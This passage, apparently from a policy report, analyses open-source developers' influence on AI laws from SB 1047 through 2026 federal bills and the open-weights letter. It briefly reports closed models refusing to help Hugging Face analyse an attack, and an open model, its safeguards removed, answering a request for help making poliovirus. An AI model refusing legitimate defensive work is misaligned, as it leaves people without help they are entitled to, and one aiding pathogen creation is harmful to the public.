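The Senate had approved the bill 32 to 1 in May, and both chambers passed the amended version by comfortable margins in August despite opposition from the open-source groups and the companies. The opponents then turned to Newsom, who vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not taking into account whether a system was used in a risky setting or made important decisions.

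The message did not mention open source, but twelve days earlier, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community." This remark is the best evidence that the developers' argument reached him.

Open-source developers were only one of several groups that opposed California's SB 1047, so Governor Gavin Newsom's veto doesn't show that they decided the outcome. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and California had good reason to keep their business. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed," and a governor with national ambitions would have found her harder to ignore than open-source developers.

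The politicians and companies also relied on the open-source argument, which let them oppose the bill on behalf of students, researchers and small startups. Those groups' complaints drew more sympathy than Meta's legal costs. But Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the bill, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, was awkward for open-source developers. If that is true, a stricter law would have to cover models that volunteers can afford to train or modify.

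### How the state laws treat open weights

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise him on frontier AI. Their report recommended the approach behind SB 53, California's current law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it drops the parts of SB 1047 that open-source developers feared most. It doesn't require a shutdown switch or make developers liable for harm caused by someone else's modified version of their model. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but they can still publish the weights later. The law applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so it doesn't cover someone who makes small changes to a large model.

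Meta would still have to publish a safety framework for a large enough open model, as OpenAI does for a closed one. The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The sponsors of these disclosure laws didn't have to exempt open-source developers, because open-weight developers can do everything the laws require.

Developers can still change a law when legislators overlook how open-source software works. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, required the makers of operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. This suited Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers make many versions of the free operating system Linux, and those versions have no central user accounts. Slater reports that after open-source organizations, developers and users objected, California exempted anyone who distributes software under a license that lets people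 "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar rule.

The age law resembles the European cases. Supporters of age checks mostly cared about phones and commercial computers, so they could exempt Linux without giving up much. Slater warns that communities need legal and technical experts to take part in lawmaking, and many small projects have none.

### The fight over open models in 2026

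Open-weight models are now three to six months behind the frontier, according to Billy Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (*Time*, 2026). A person can download a model, remove its safeguards and use it where its developer can't see. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked such a model for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered.

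Chinese companies produce many of the strongest open models, which has made the subject more political. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reconsidering a ban on Chinese models. Four days after that report, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in which they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter didn't mention China. Slater counted more than 250 signers by September.

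The signers accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because nobody can recall a model once it is released, and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

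Both sides could point to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that month. For critics of open weights, it showed what freely available models might do once they caught up. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, so the company used open models on its own computers.

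Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open models are harder to control because their developers can't withdraw or update them. Anthropic says it does not want a ban. Masnick (2026) replied on the technology blog Techdirt that the company's preferred restrictions would remove everything that makes open models useful.

The White House has so far left open models alone. In August, it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration told companies it was considering adding open models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government still had not published the framework.

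This exemption is poor evidence of open-source developers' influence, because the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the meetings where it explained the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit their models for review. The exemption could spare such companies some regulation, but it also means that the Chinese models that worry Washington most go unreviewed. Rules written to close that gap might also apply to American models.

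By October there was still no general ban on Chinese open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response that includes limits on government purchases and support for American alternatives. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

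The larger threat to open-weight developers now comes from general safety bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would set government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

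That liability clause could revive the argument over SB 1047. If a volunteer modifies an open model and it then hacks a bank, lawmakers will have to decide whether the volunteer or the original developer is responsible. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, does not mention open weights, so developers have a chance to propose wording before the sponsors introduce the bill.

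Open-source developers will probably find it hard to get a full exemption. Reviewing a model before release is arguably more important when the model is open, because the developer can't fix copies that others have already downloaded. Developers could instead ask for a high threshold, a clear point at which responsibility moves to the person who modifies a model, and tests that a nonprofit can afford. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model's assessed safety determines how openly its developer may release it.

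A ban would also be difficult to enforce, which gives open-source developers some power that doesn't depend on lawmakers' sympathy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A legislator who knows people will keep copying an existing model may prefer to regulate the next one before release.

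### How far companies direct the community's voice

Large companies organized the 2026 letter. Masnick says Nvidia put it together, while the independent developer Simon Willison wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" it (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). The signers include Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub; Hugging Face, whose investors include Nvidia, Google and Amazon; and the Linux Foundation, which depends heavily on corporate members.

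Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run their own models, and cloud companies can rent them the computers. None of the letter's first signers sold access to a closed frontier model, but OpenAI and Google signed within days, after reporters had noticed their absence. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the industry wants but weak evidence of what independent developers think.

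Companies have also used the community's language for their own requests. In 2023 *Grassroots innovation in open models*, from Stability AI, a startup that released its own open models, proposed changes to the EU AI Act on behalf of "frontline developers, researchers, and organizations." LAION, which had received computing power from Stability AI, used similar terms in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. LAION had its own reasons to worry about the Act, so that support doesn't make its letter astroturfing, but a lawmaker who received both letters might have overestimated how many separate groups were complaining.

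The open-source community sometimes opposes its sponsors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, has said for years that Meta's Llama license doesn't meet it, partly because the license restricts who may use the model and for what. Meta still calls Llama open source. The dispute matters in Europe, where only models with a free and open-source license qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Initiative's refusal to support Meta on this point suggests that Meta doesn't control what the community says.

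The foundations behind the Cyber Resilience Act campaign and the Linux developers who objected to California's age law were defending their own work. They are better examples of users speaking for themselves than almost anyone Uber or Airbnb mobilized. But in disputes over frontier models, independent developers are usually defending something a company made.

In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software companies, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, stressing that they lower costs for companies across the economy (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). As long as their interests coincide with those of large companies, independent developers benefit from lobbying they could not afford themselves. But they can't make a company release its next model. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive,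 Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. If Meta or Nvidia decided that openness was no longer profitable, volunteers could keep improving the models they had already downloaded, but they could not afford to train a new frontier model.
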